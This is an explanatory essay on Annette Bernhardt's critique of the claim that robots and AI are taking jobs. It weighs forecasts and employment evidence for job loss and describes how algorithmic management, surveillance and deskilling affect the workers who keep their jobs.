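# Annette Bernhardt's critique of the claim that robots and AI are taking our jobs

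## What does Annette Bernhardt object to in the talk of robots taking jobs?

Annette Bernhardt is a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies low-wage work and how technology affects it. Since 2017 she has argued that public discussion of technology and work focuses too much on automation, the use of technology to do work that people did. In her view, the discussion neglects what technology does to people who keep their jobs, and it treats the course of events as inevitable when companies, investors, employers and governments decide it. Bernhardt accepts that technology can destroy jobs. She counts job loss among the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and has proposed help for workers who lose their jobs.

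Bernhardt received a doctorate in sociology from the University of Chicago in 1993. She studied technology early in her career, and her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1998 case study of banking, "What Technology Can and Cannot Do", written with Douglas Slater. But most of her work concerned pay and legal protection for low-wage workers. From 2008 to 2013 she was policy co-director of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights organization. She was also a principal investigator of *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* (2009), which documented high rates of minimum wage and overtime violations, according to the California Policy Lab's *Annette Bernhardt* page. At Berkeley's Labor Center she directed the Low-Wage Work Program from 2017 to 2020 and began directing the Technology and Work Program in 2021.

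It is unclear whether Bernhardt still directs the UC Berkeley Labor Center's Technology and Work Program. She signed an article as director in November 2025, but the center then advertised for a director to start in spring 2026. The job site Tallo dated its copy of the listing, *Technology and Work Program Director (Full Specialist)*, to March 2026. The center didn't mention Bernhardt in the advertisement or explain why the post was open. It described the program's goal as ensuring that AI and other digital technologies "benefit rather than harm workers". Bernhardt's writing on robots and jobs is part of that effort, and she writes as an advocate as well as a researcher.

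### Fear of mass unemployment and the case for basic income

The argument was already some years old when Bernhardt joined it in 2017. In April 2015 the Roosevelt Institute's *Technology and the Future of Work* (2015) described a debate that had captured the attention of the media and academics, in which scholars, technologists and practitioners differed over focus and timeframe as much as over diagnosis. MIT's *The Work of the Future* illustrates the mood of the following years. A widely cited study had projected that robots or AI could soon do nearly half of all jobs in industrialized countries. A *New Yorker* cover of late 2017 showed robots striding to work past a human beggar, and six commercials in the 2019 Super Bowl featured robots or AI assistants. The California Future of Work Commission (2019) told its new members of a common belief in "an unprecedented wave of automation" that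 would displace all kinds of jobs.

Many people saw basic income, an unconditional cash grant from the government to everyone, as the right response. They reasoned that if machines were going to do the work, many households would lose their wages and the state would have to get money to them another way. *Boston Review* devoted its spring 2017 issue to a forum on the idea. The editors' introduction, which the Basic Income Earth Network reproduced, presents worry about "future mass unemployment" as the context in which basic income had won supporters "from Silicon Valley to labor". Brishen Rogers, a law professor at Temple University, wrote the lead article, and Bernhardt was one of twelve respondents. Some contributors feared a basic income that ignored workers' power and the quality of work. Bernhardt objected that people had begun to discuss compensation before anyone had asked whether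 the machines had to replace workers.

### Three claims, and why they are separable

Bernhardt's texts contain three claims that readers easily run together.

Bernhardt objects first that people exaggerate the coming loss of jobs. In her 2017 Boston Review essay, she spends half a sentence on this, writing that "fleets of omniscient robots are decades away". She devoted the opening slides of a 2019 talk to it, but by 2025 she was no longer raising the point.

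She also argues that automation is only one of the ways technology affects work. Employers also use technology to change how much skill a job takes, move work to contractors, and monitor and schedule workers. She has made this argument in everything she has written on the subject since 2017.

Finally, she argues that people decide which machines to develop and how to use them, so the present course of technology is one of several possible ones. In 2017 she made this point against supporters of basic income, and in 2025 she made it against the wider talk about AI.

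A reader could accept any of these objections and reject the rest. An engineer who expects robots to stay clumsy for thirty years would agree with Bernhardt that the predictions run high, but might also think that machines will replace people as soon as they are good enough, whatever governments do. An economist who expects AI to do most office work within five years would think Bernhardt was wrong about the scale of the threat, but can still agree that legislatures could forbid some uses of AI, tax others and pay for different research. Those choices are more urgent if the threat is large. Software that sets an exhausting pace harms a warehouse worker whether or not a robot later takes the job.

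Each claim also requires different evidence. Researchers can test a prediction of mass unemployment by counting jobs. To learn whether work has become faster or more closely watched, they have to survey workers or study workplaces. To learn whether the outcome could have been different, they have to compare firms, industries or countries that made different decisions.

The claim about choice also doesn't show that heavy job losses are unlikely, because employers who compete on cost may nearly all choose to cut jobs. An observer who expects this can predict heavy losses while agreeing with Bernhardt that the technology doesn't force employers to make that choice.

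### The charge of fatalism

Bernhardt opened the 2017 essay by saying that humans create technology and can shape its path, "at least for now". She then criticized supporters of basic income, and progressives generally, for "a near-fatalistic acceptance of the current path of technological development". They either avoided the topic, she wrote, or saw automation as inevitable. She called this "a striking retreat" for a movement that routinely challenges the market discipline of capitalism. She was accusing progressives of inconsistency, because they fight over wages, taxes and labor law but accept whatever machines the market delivers.

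Bernhardt gives little support for this as a description of the movement. She neither quotes nor names a fatalist, and she credits Rogers, the one advocate she discusses, with wanting a stronger public sector and stronger collective bargaining laws. People also support basic income for reasons unrelated to robots; the forum's editors mention racial justice and equality. Her point is better read as one about what an argument for basic income can leave out. A cash grant works the same way whichever machines companies build, so a person who asks only for the grant never has to ask about the machines. Bernhardt expected that society would "likely need some form of income replacement" in the future, and she offered her proposal as "a friendly amendment".

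Bernhardt wanted the discussion to include control over technology, both in its development (which technologies people create, and for what ends) and in its use (how employers fit it into the organization of work). Her example was self-driving trucks. She imagined a cost-benefit analysis that would count the workers displaced, the lifetime earnings they lost, and the effects on their health and on their children's earnings. If the benefits still exceeded the costs, society would at least know how much it owed the drivers. She also suggested that a form of truck automation might emerge that kept part of the workforce to guide and manage the fleet. Already in 2017, then, she took displacement seriously enough to propose measuring it, and she was often considering a choice between different forms of automation.

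Bernhardt also called on progressives to look beyond "the current fixation on automation". She wrote that technology has many "equally important" effects on work. It can deskill a task, so that it requires less skill or judgment, or do the reverse. It can change what consumers buy and so create new industries and jobs. Companies can use it to outsource work, assemble a labor force across the world, match people with jobs in new ways, and break up workforces or bring them together. Several of these effects can be good for workers. Bernhardt did not explain how she judged them to be as important as automation, and they plainly are not for someone who has just lost a job.

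Later in the essay, Bernhardt observed that much technological change is incremental and affects single tasks instead of whole jobs, so that many small decisions add up to a change in skill requirements, discretion and chances of promotion. Managers and their consultants make these decisions in ordinary workplaces, about particular pieces of equipment. Anyone who studies only the disappearance of whole occupations will tend to miss them, and can then more easily believe that nobody decides anything. Her case for looking beyond job loss therefore supports her attack on fatalism, though neither depends on the other.

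Bernhardt conceded that the control she asked for would take "an enormous amount of power" over the private sector, government and universities. She argued that basic income would take just as much, since its supporters must raise the revenue, and Rogers's version would also require Congress to rewrite labor law. The comparison is fair on political will but leaves out a difference in know-how. Governments have long experience of collecting taxes and sending out payments, but to steer invention they would also need to know which designs to ask for. Bernhardt acknowledged this difficulty. Engineers can often design for augmentation, in which technology helps a worker do a task instead of replacing the worker, but she wrote that how to influence that choice "is not yet clear".

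### From the "robots apocalypse" to the missing actors

In September 2019 Bernhardt spoke to the California Future of Work Commission, a group of union leaders, executives, academics and officials who were to recommend a plan for the state. *Beyond automation* (Bernhardt 2019), her slides for the talk, opens with the heading "Reassessing the robots apocalypse" and three distinctions that she said were changing the automation debate, including the one between tasks and jobs. She then turned to questions "beyond automation": how to grow good jobs in which people work alongside technology, how to use technology against inequality and bias, and what responsibility employers and the tech sector bear.

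Bernhardt listed six aspects of work that technology can change. One is the amount of work, which she described as "job creation and destruction". The other five are the content of work, its distribution among groups of people, its quality, how firms organize it, and how they control it.

The Institute for the Future (2019), which helped coordinate the commission, summed up part of the meeting by saying that a robot apocalypse is "neither inevitable nor even likely". This is the institute's wording, not Bernhardt's, and it combines two claims that need separate support. "Not likely" is a forecast that later events could refute, while "not inevitable" means that the outcome depends on choice, which could still be true after a decade of heavy job losses. Where the institute cites Bernhardt by name, it is about the data that employers gather on workers. She thought there was perhaps a two-year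 window to shape the rules for it. In that record, at least, the urgency she expressed was about data rather than displacement.

In Fortune (2022), Korberg and Bahat made a complaint similar to Bernhardt's. They argued that attention to "robot-driven job loss" had led the country to ignore what workers kept asking for, such as stability, a voice on the job and pay that supports a family. Their complaint is narrower than Bernhardt's because a person could accept it and still believe that the course of technology is fixed.

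By November 2025 Bernhardt's emphasis had shifted. In *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025), she and Mishal Khan, a senior researcher in the Berkeley program, reviewed a year of state bills on technology at work. They listed job automation among the harms that workers and researchers report, alongside surveillance, discrimination and automated firing. They attributed a new wave of concern about job loss to the "expanded capabilities" of current technology, and described having to train one's own replacement as one of the threats that generative AI poses "to a wide range of workers". They did not call such fears exaggerated.

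Khan and Bernhardt object that much discussion of AI treats the goals and trajectory of its development as beyond challenge, "with job loss as the only possible outcome". Their example is the sentence "AI is going to automate all our jobs", which leaves out the companies that design the technology, the venture capitalists who fund it, the vendors who turn it into products, and the employers who use it. Each of these makes decisions that other people can try to influence. For example, a union can bargain with an employer, and a legislature can set conditions on what a vendor sells. Khan and Bernhardt called the story of inevitable job loss "profoundly defeatist and disempowering" and ranked it among the biggest obstacles to good policy.

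Bernhardt makes two criticisms of the claim that robots are taking our jobs. The first, that it leaves out causes, is correct. The second, that believing it discourages people from acting, may well be right, but a discouraging prediction can still come true. A speaker who doesn't mention employers may also have considered them and concluded that they will automate whatever they can. Khan and Bernhardt come close to this expectation themselves when they warn that, without input from labor, the use of AI may revert to "default scenarios of exploitation or automation by employers".

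Bernhardt mentioned her doubt about the scale of job loss in 2017, put it first in 2019 and did not repeat it in 2025. Over the same period she insisted more sharply on choice and began to list the parties responsible. She first argued against progressives who had given up on governing technology, and later against nearly everyone who talks about AI. The omission in 2025 should not be read as a retraction, since Bernhardt has not said that she changed her mind and the three texts differ in kind. One is a short polemic, one is a set of slides without the spoken words, and one is a co-authored survey of legislation, which offered little occasion to argue about forecasts. Still, a critic who cites rising job losses against her would now be disputing mainly what she argued in 2019.

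The 2025 article gives some evidence for the remaining claim. Khan and Bernhardt report that Illinois now prohibits replacing mental health workers and community college faculty with AI, so a legislature did decide for those occupations in that state. In the same year, lawmakers elsewhere went the other way and introduced dozens of bills to let companies run driverless vehicles. Neither kind of law covers the choice Bernhardt singled out in 2017, which is what to develop in the first place.

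## Why does Bernhardt think forecasts of job loss mislead, and do they?

Bernhardt challenged predictions of mass job loss most directly on one slide of her 2019 talk to California's Future of Work Commission. She drew three distinctions: tasks differ from jobs, "technical feasibility is not the same as adoption", and technology can create jobs as well as automate them. She doesn't explain these distinctions in the slides or name a forecast that gets them wrong. All three are familiar in labor economics, though, and each points to a step that an automation forecast (an estimate of how many jobs technology could or will replace) may skip.

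### How a task becomes a lost job, or doesn't

A machine may be able to do only some of the tasks that make up a job. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* describes a talk in which the MIT economist David Autor used proofreading as an example. Software took over the spell-checking, and proofreaders turned to helping people write. Their wages rose, but their numbers fell. An occupation can therefore survive automation even if many of its workers lose their jobs, because fewer people can handle the remaining tasks.

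Even when a machine can do the work, somebody has to decide to use it. In 1589 William Lee invented a frame for knitting stockings, and Queen Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared it would turn hand-knitters into beggars. Employers today have other reasons to hold back, such as cost. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that customers may want to deal with a person and that institutions may need a person to hold accountable.

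Automation also makes products cheaper, and people may then buy so much more that employment grows. The economist James Bessen studied the power loom, which automated about 98% of the labor in a yard of cloth. The number of weaving jobs still rose, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *How Software Automation Changes Work*. Since each yard needed a fiftieth of the old labor, output must have grown more than fiftyfold.

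Telephone operators of the time, by contrast, lost their jobs when AT&T moved to mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940, according to a working paper by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross cited in Equitable Growth's *Exploring the impact of automation and new technologies*. A growing occupation also isn't necessarily a good one. In Autor's other case, taxi driving, employment rose 249% between 2000 and 2020 as Uber made the work easier to enter, but wages stagnated.

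### The estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk

The best-known forecast when Bernhardt spoke was by two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne, who estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation".

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether computer-controlled equipment could do every task in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. For all 702 occupations in the study, they then took nine scores from a US Labor Department database, covering skills such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, which they thought would be hardest to computerize. They used a statistical model to relate the scores to the 70 yes-or-no judgments and estimate a probability of computerization for every occupation. They classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 0.7, and 47% of American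 workers were in such occupations.

That percentage covers whole occupations rather than expected job losses. It includes all cashiers, for example, although Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many of them would lose their jobs. They checked the model by hiding half of their own judgments and seeing whether it could reproduce them. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This showed that their judgments were consistent, but not that they were right about what machines could do.

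Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out future wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count new jobs. They had conceded most of the points on Bernhardt's slide six years before she presented it. But they also gave some support to the journalists who turned their 47% figure into an alarming prediction. They suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two", called their probabilities "a rough timeline", and wrote that computers were likely to replace most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff.

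Later researchers looked at the tasks individual workers did rather than at whole occupations. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) used a survey in which workers reported what they did. People with the same job title did different things, and many workers in supposedly high-risk occupations also did tasks that were hard to automate. They estimated that 9% of jobs in the United States were at high risk. In *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) put the share at 14% across 32 countries and expected another 32% of jobs to change substantially. The fall from 47% to 9% shows how much the estimate depends on treating an occupation as a single unit. Like the earlier forecast, these studies estimated what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them or how many new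 jobs would appear.

The first of Frey and Osborne's two decades ended in 2023, and by then employment had grown in jobs that forecasters once considered at high risk, according to *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024). The second decade runs to 2033, so it is too early to judge their longer timeline. Their ranking of which occupations were most at risk has held up less well. They expected low-wage, low-skill jobs to go first and thought that creative and social work would be safe for a decade or two. They considered even a typed conversation difficult for a computer, but chatbots now hold such conversations with more than a billion people, and the current worry is about graduates in office jobs. Bernhardt's distinctions help forecasters avoid overestimating job loss, but forecasters can also underestimate what machines will be able to do.

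Some later forecasts allowed for the factors Bernhardt had listed. *Don't Panic* (2026), from CEI, a free-market think tank that considers fears of job loss overblown, collects several examples. In 2023 the World Economic Forum projected that automation would destroy 83 million jobs and create 69 million by 2027, a net loss equal to 2% of the global workforce. McKinsey counted hours instead of jobs and projected that AI-driven automation could replace 30% of current work hours by 2030.

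Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went much further in 2025, saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, called this highly unlikely because earlier predictions of collapse had proved premature. Amodei's forecast is at least about unemployment itself, and it can be checked by 2030.

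### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the three distinctions work together. Suppose that 100 people do a certain kind of work, spread evenly across employers, and that AI can do 40% of their tasks. If only half of the employers adopt the technology, it saves 20% of the labor, and 80 workers can produce the same output as before. If lower prices then raise demand by 10%, employers need 88 workers, so 12 jobs are lost, not the 40 that would appear in a careless headline.

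Now suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks, every employer adopts it, and demand doubles. Ten workers could produce the old output, so 20 can produce twice as much. Eighty of the original 100 jobs have gone, even though demand has doubled.

The calculation is the same in both cases:

workers needed = 100 × (1 − share of tasks automated × share of employers adopting) × (new demand ÷ old demand)

The calculation assumes that all tasks take the same time and that employers can combine the remaining ones into fewer full jobs. To keep all 100 workers, demand would have to rise by 25% in the milder case and to ten times its old level in the harsher one. Demand for cloth grew more than tenfold in the 19th century, but demand for most products probably could not. The distinctions can lower a forecast of job loss, but they don't guarantee that the loss will be small.

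### Jobs since the release of ChatGPT

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US does not have mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). But the rate combines all ages and occupations, omits people who have stopped looking for work, and does not show what unemployment would have been without AI.

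Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab looked instead at the mix of occupations. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reported broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their method would catch a large movement out of threatened occupations, but it could easily miss a smaller change, such as firms keeping experienced programmers while no longer hiring beginners.

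In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe roughly that change. They used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026, and grouped occupations by exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. They found no widespread displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

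The cause is much less certain than the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of people in each occupation with degrees halved that difference, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education might be the real explanation, or AI might have its effect through education, since chatbots are good at what people learn from textbooks. The gap is also larger in these payroll data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, called the AI diagnosis flawed. They and other researchers found that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT.

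Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mostly to augment their own work. This is the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce such a pattern. But it rests on one company's records of how people use its chatbot, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to call their results causal.

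Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. This held when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one.

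These findings can be reconciled. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data but counts as employed in the household survey. There could also have been a modest rise even though no significant one was found, and three summer months are a limited sample.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. It rose because people took longer to find work, not because they were leaving jobs faster. But the economist Erika McEntarfer said in HRD America's *AI jobs apocalypse?* that unemployment seemed to be rising fastest among the workers least exposed to AI, and that the number of software developers was still growing. The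 two accounts conflict on unemployment, and such comparisons can change with the period and the measure of exposure.

Kaymak's finding fits the payroll evidence, in which young people's losses came mainly from reduced hiring. Layoff counts miss such losses. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 148 million jobs. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or keep quiet about cuts that AI made possible. The count therefore can't establish how many jobs have been lost to AI, just as a low unemployment rate doesn't show that none have been.

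The evidence so far supports Bernhardt against the claim that AI has already caused mass job loss. But in the payroll data, openings for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI have fallen substantially, and AI is a plausible cause.

### Why past adjustment may be a poor guide

All of this evidence comes from a period when AI mostly helped with parts of jobs. Companies now also use AI agents, which carry out long sequences of steps with little supervision. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Companies also use agents in software, customer service and office administration, so a worker who leaves one of these fields may encounter agents in the next one too.

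This weakens each of Bernhardt's distinctions. The gap between tasks and jobs protects workers as long as some tasks can be done only by people, and agents can increasingly link tasks together as well as perform them. Adoption may be faster than it was for machinery, because an agent can use software that an office already has, and it may also be very cheap. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor spending with three cents of AI spending. The paper also states that substitution inside firms does not prove a fall in total employment, since demand for workers could grow elsewhere. But new demand creates jobs only if employers need people to meet it, and an agent that can do the old work may also be able to do much of the new work.

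Forecasters disagree about how soon this will matter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published the same month, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

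Patel's date is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues write mainly about what people will do with it, so both could be right for several years. This is Bernhardt's distinction between feasibility and adoption, applied to a far more capable technology. Its weakness is that competition can speed up adoption. If new firms can do the same work with a tenth of the staff, established ones may have to change quickly or lose their customers. Slow adoption also gives workers and governments more time, but it doesn't determine how many jobs will eventually remain.

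OpenAI's own results partly support the cautious view. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves its models to users. Even in a company eager to automate its own research, agents still do some tasks within a job much better than others. But their overall success rate doubled in seven months, so that difference may not last.

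### "Fleets of omniscient robots"

Bernhardt (2017) said that omniscient robots were "decades away" as part of an argument about priorities. She added that plenty of technologies already affected workers, or soon would, and proposed help such as retraining and funds for affected industries. She gave no evidence for the timeline, and "omniscient" is such a high standard that the prediction can hardly turn out wrong.

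A fairer test is whether robots can do a wide range of physical work in settings that haven't been specially arranged. In 2026 they can do some of it. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a factory is much more orderly than a home. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

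Demonstrations can make robots look more capable than they are. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* points out that most videos of humanoids folding laundry or sorting parts leave out the people standing nearby. Further progress depends partly on good training data about the physical world, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Fleets of general-purpose robots had not arrived by late 2026, nine years after Bernhardt wrote. But the estimate of "decades" now looks risky, and capable robots would not need to be omniscient to replace many workers.

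The remark was also a poor guide to where the threat would come from. The young workers who have lost ground since 2022 are in occupations exposed to chatbots and other software, which don't need robot bodies.

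## What does Bernhardt say technology does to the jobs that remain?

New technology can make a job faster, duller or worse paid without eliminating it. Five of the six aspects of work that Bernhardt listed in her 2019 talk concern such changes rather than the number of jobs: content, distribution, quality, organization and control. Her slides briefly mention three examples: a shift from long-distance to short-distance trucking, job quality at meal-kit warehouses, and algorithmic management in e-commerce warehouses. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers, or to help managers do so. The Labor Center commissioned outside researchers to study these industries, and their reports describe most of the aspects she listed in more detail.

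Technology can both add and remove work in the grocery business. Benner, Mason and colleagues (2020) found in *Delivering Insecurity* that online ordering creates jobs because customers now pay people to pick and deliver food they used to collect themselves. They also expected self-checkout machines to reduce the number of cashiers. In the meal-kit part of the business, the concern is job quality. Workers who pack the kits reported unpredictable schedules and earnings, and said they worried about their safety.

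Technology can change what a job involves. In *The Future of Warehouse Work*, Gutelius and Theodore (2019) describe the Kiva robotic system, which simplifies picking products for an order. New workers need less training, so companies can more easily use temporary staff. Technology can also shift work between groups of people. *Change and Uncertainty, Not Apocalypse* (Carré, Tilly and colleagues, 2020) reports that about two-thirds of grocery cashiers are women, while the e-commerce workforce is whiter and more male than that of retail as a whole. If online sales grow while stores cut cashiers, women can lose work even when total employment holds steady.

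Nursing is a recent example of reorganized work. Apps now hire out nurses as gig workers, much as Uber does with drivers. The AI Now Institute reported in 2026 that algorithms help set the nurses' pay and decide whether to deactivate their accounts.

Bernhardt's list includes both upskilling and deskilling, so no outcome could contradict it. She made a testable claim in *Data and Algorithms at Work*, a 2021 report with Lisa Kresge and Reem Suleiman, who were researchers in her program. Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman (2022) attached the report to their *General Comments by the UC Berkeley Labor Center*, a submission to the White House. In the report, they argued that an almost complete lack of regulation gives employers "strong incentives" to use digital technology in ways that can harm workers. They drew on published research, vendors' materials, and interviews with experts and workers.

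### From a barcode scan to a dismissal

The report focuses on control, which it illustrates with a warehouse example. A worker scans each product with a handheld or wearable device, and software uses the scans to calculate the worker's speed, errors and idle time between products. The software then compares these figures with the employer's quota. It may send the worker a message to speed up, or show everyone's scores on a leaderboard. If a worker's score stays low, some systems automatically send human resources a notice to fire them.

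The employer decides what to count, how high to set the quota, and whether a manager looks into a low score before acting on it. The last decision matters because a scanner can't record why there was a long gap between scans. The worker might have been idle, or a pallet might have been blocking the aisle.

Other companies use scores to decide schedules and pay. A system called Percolata uses cameras in shops to measure customer traffic and workers' activity, estimates each worker's sales productivity, and uses those estimates to set schedules. The grocery app Shipt turned its performance data into a formula for "effort-based" pay, which made it hard for workers to see how the company calculated their earnings. Some restaurants evaluate servers using ratings that customers enter on tablets at the table. One waiter told Bernhardt and colleagues that a customer had posted a bad review because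 the kitchen was slow, and that the manager hadn't accepted this explanation.

*Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, attributes much of the harm to these systems' continual comparison of workers. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest tenth of its staff every week. If everyone works 20% faster, a tenth will still be warned, and a pace that was safe in March may put a worker at risk in June. Knowing the rule doesn't help much, because each worker's position depends on how hard the others work.

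This process can harm workers without eliminating their jobs. Employers deskill work when they break it into simple, measured tasks, and workers may get lower pay, less training and fewer chances of promotion as a result. Rising quotas cause work intensification, which means employers expect workers to work faster or do more in the same hours. Constant instructions leave workers little room to use their own judgment.

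Discrimination can occur before work starts. If a company trains hiring software to find applicants who resemble its current staff, and the staff are mostly white men, the software will tend to prefer white men. The job still exists, but someone else gets it. In 2021 Bernhardt and her co-authors considered discrimination the best documented of the harms, especially in hiring. The journal article *The Data-Driven Workplace and the Case for Worker Technology Rights* (Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman, 2023) again lists it with deskilling, unsafe work speeds and the loss of autonomy and dignity.

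These harms don't always occur together. Government agencies use chatbots to answer simple questions about benefits. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, this typically hasn't reduced the number of jobs, because agencies have so many inquiries to handle. But staff now get the complicated calls one after another. Their work requires more skill and can exhaust them, particularly if managers still expect the old number of calls per hour.

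Measurement can also place conflicting demands on workers. A delivery driver described an app that scored braking, turning and acceleration. The company disciplined drivers who scored badly, so this driver slowed down and fell behind on deliveries.

Bernhardt and her co-authors also warned that monitoring can prepare a job for automation. Developers train chatbots on recordings of call center workers and use data from monitored truck drivers to develop autonomous vehicles. An employer who has broken a job into standard steps and recorded people performing them has already done part of the work needed to automate it. Monitoring may therefore first make a job worse and then help eliminate it, so the jobs that remain may not last long. This warning has become more important as AI agents have spread since 2021.

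### What researchers found in five industries

From 2018 to 2022, the Labor Center and Working Partnerships USA, a California advocacy group, published studies of trucking, warehouses, health care, retail and food delivery. Bernhardt advised the researchers but did not write the reports, and the conclusions are the researchers' own. The Ford Foundation and other foundations paid for the project. The California council of the Service Employees International Union also helped fund the health care study.

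The researchers relied mainly on interviews and trade shows. Gutelius and Theodore did 29 interviews with consultants, warehouse operators, retailers and technology providers. Carré and colleagues did about 60 for the retail study, mostly with consultants, vendors and retailers. Benner and colleagues spoke to more than 60 executives, technologists and consultants about food delivery. For *Technological Change in Health Care Delivery*, Litwin (2020) did 32 interviews, including some with union representatives. These methods were good for finding out what companies planned to buy and what might stop them, but weaker for learning what the technology did to workers, whom the researchers seldom interviewed outside trucking.

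The clearest forecast of job loss was for trucking. In *Driverless?*, Viscelli (2018) used interviews with engineers, trucking firms, drivers and others to compare six ways companies might use autonomous trucks. He put the number of jobs at risk at 294,000, counting only those that consisted almost entirely of highway driving. Earlier reports had suggested that nearly all of the 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers in the United States could lose their jobs. In the scenario he considered most likely, local drivers would take trailers to depots beside the highway, driverless trucks would haul them between cities, and other local drivers would finish the trip.

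Viscelli thought that local driving might eventually gain more jobs than long-distance driving lost, but that the new jobs would be worse. About 83,000 of the threatened jobs were among the best in the industry, with high union membership and average pay of roughly $60,000 to $69,000. Local pickup and delivery drivers averaged about $36,000. FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead* quotes him on the risk that "there won't be enough good jobs". A driver who moved from the best-paid of these jobs to local delivery would lose about half of their income, but total employment would not change.

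Viscelli also described an alternative in which one human driver leads a convoy of driverless trucks. This approach posed fewer technical problems than the most likely scenario and would leave better long-distance jobs. It resembles the truck automation Bernhardt imagined in 2017.

Gutelius and Theodore expected warehouse employment to keep growing for five to ten years because online shopping was growing so fast, but they expected technology to reduce the number of workers over the long term. They were more immediately concerned about the pace of work. Amazon, for example, had introduced a video game called MissionRacer in which workers competed to assemble orders fastest. A summary of the study, *Technological Change in the U.S. Logistics Industry*, emphasizes faster work, surveillance and new safety hazards more than job loss.

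Gutelius and Theodore reported that warehouse workers were injured at nearly twice the rate of other private-sector workers. This doesn't show how much of the danger comes from monitoring, because warehouse workers also lift heavy goods, often in buildings without heating or air conditioning. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare similar warehouses with and without electronic quotas.

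Carré and colleagues rejected predictions that online shopping would wipe out stores, but they expected fewer cashiers and possibly fewer junior managers. These losses can also harm people who keep their jobs. Many women and young men enter retail as cashiers, and some become supervisors, so a store that cuts both positions removes a common way into retail and one of the promotions that can follow.

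Retail executives and technology companies told Carré and colleagues that machines would free staff from routine tasks and let them do more skilled, better-paid work. The researchers doubted this because retailers had spent decades holding down labor costs. That record is a good reason for doubt, but the researchers were predicting how managers would use new tools and had not yet seen the results in most stores.

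Health care jobs looked the most secure. Litwin thought that hospitals might use delivery robots to employ fewer orderlies, dietary clerks and laundry workers, but Working Partnerships USA summarized his study as finding that the most likely technologies would not reduce overall demand for health care jobs. The economist John Van Reenen, who was not part of the project, told MIT News in 2020 that his own work and a few other studies had found no significant job displacement or fall in wages from health care technology. His evidence agrees with Litwin's on employment but does not support fears about pay.

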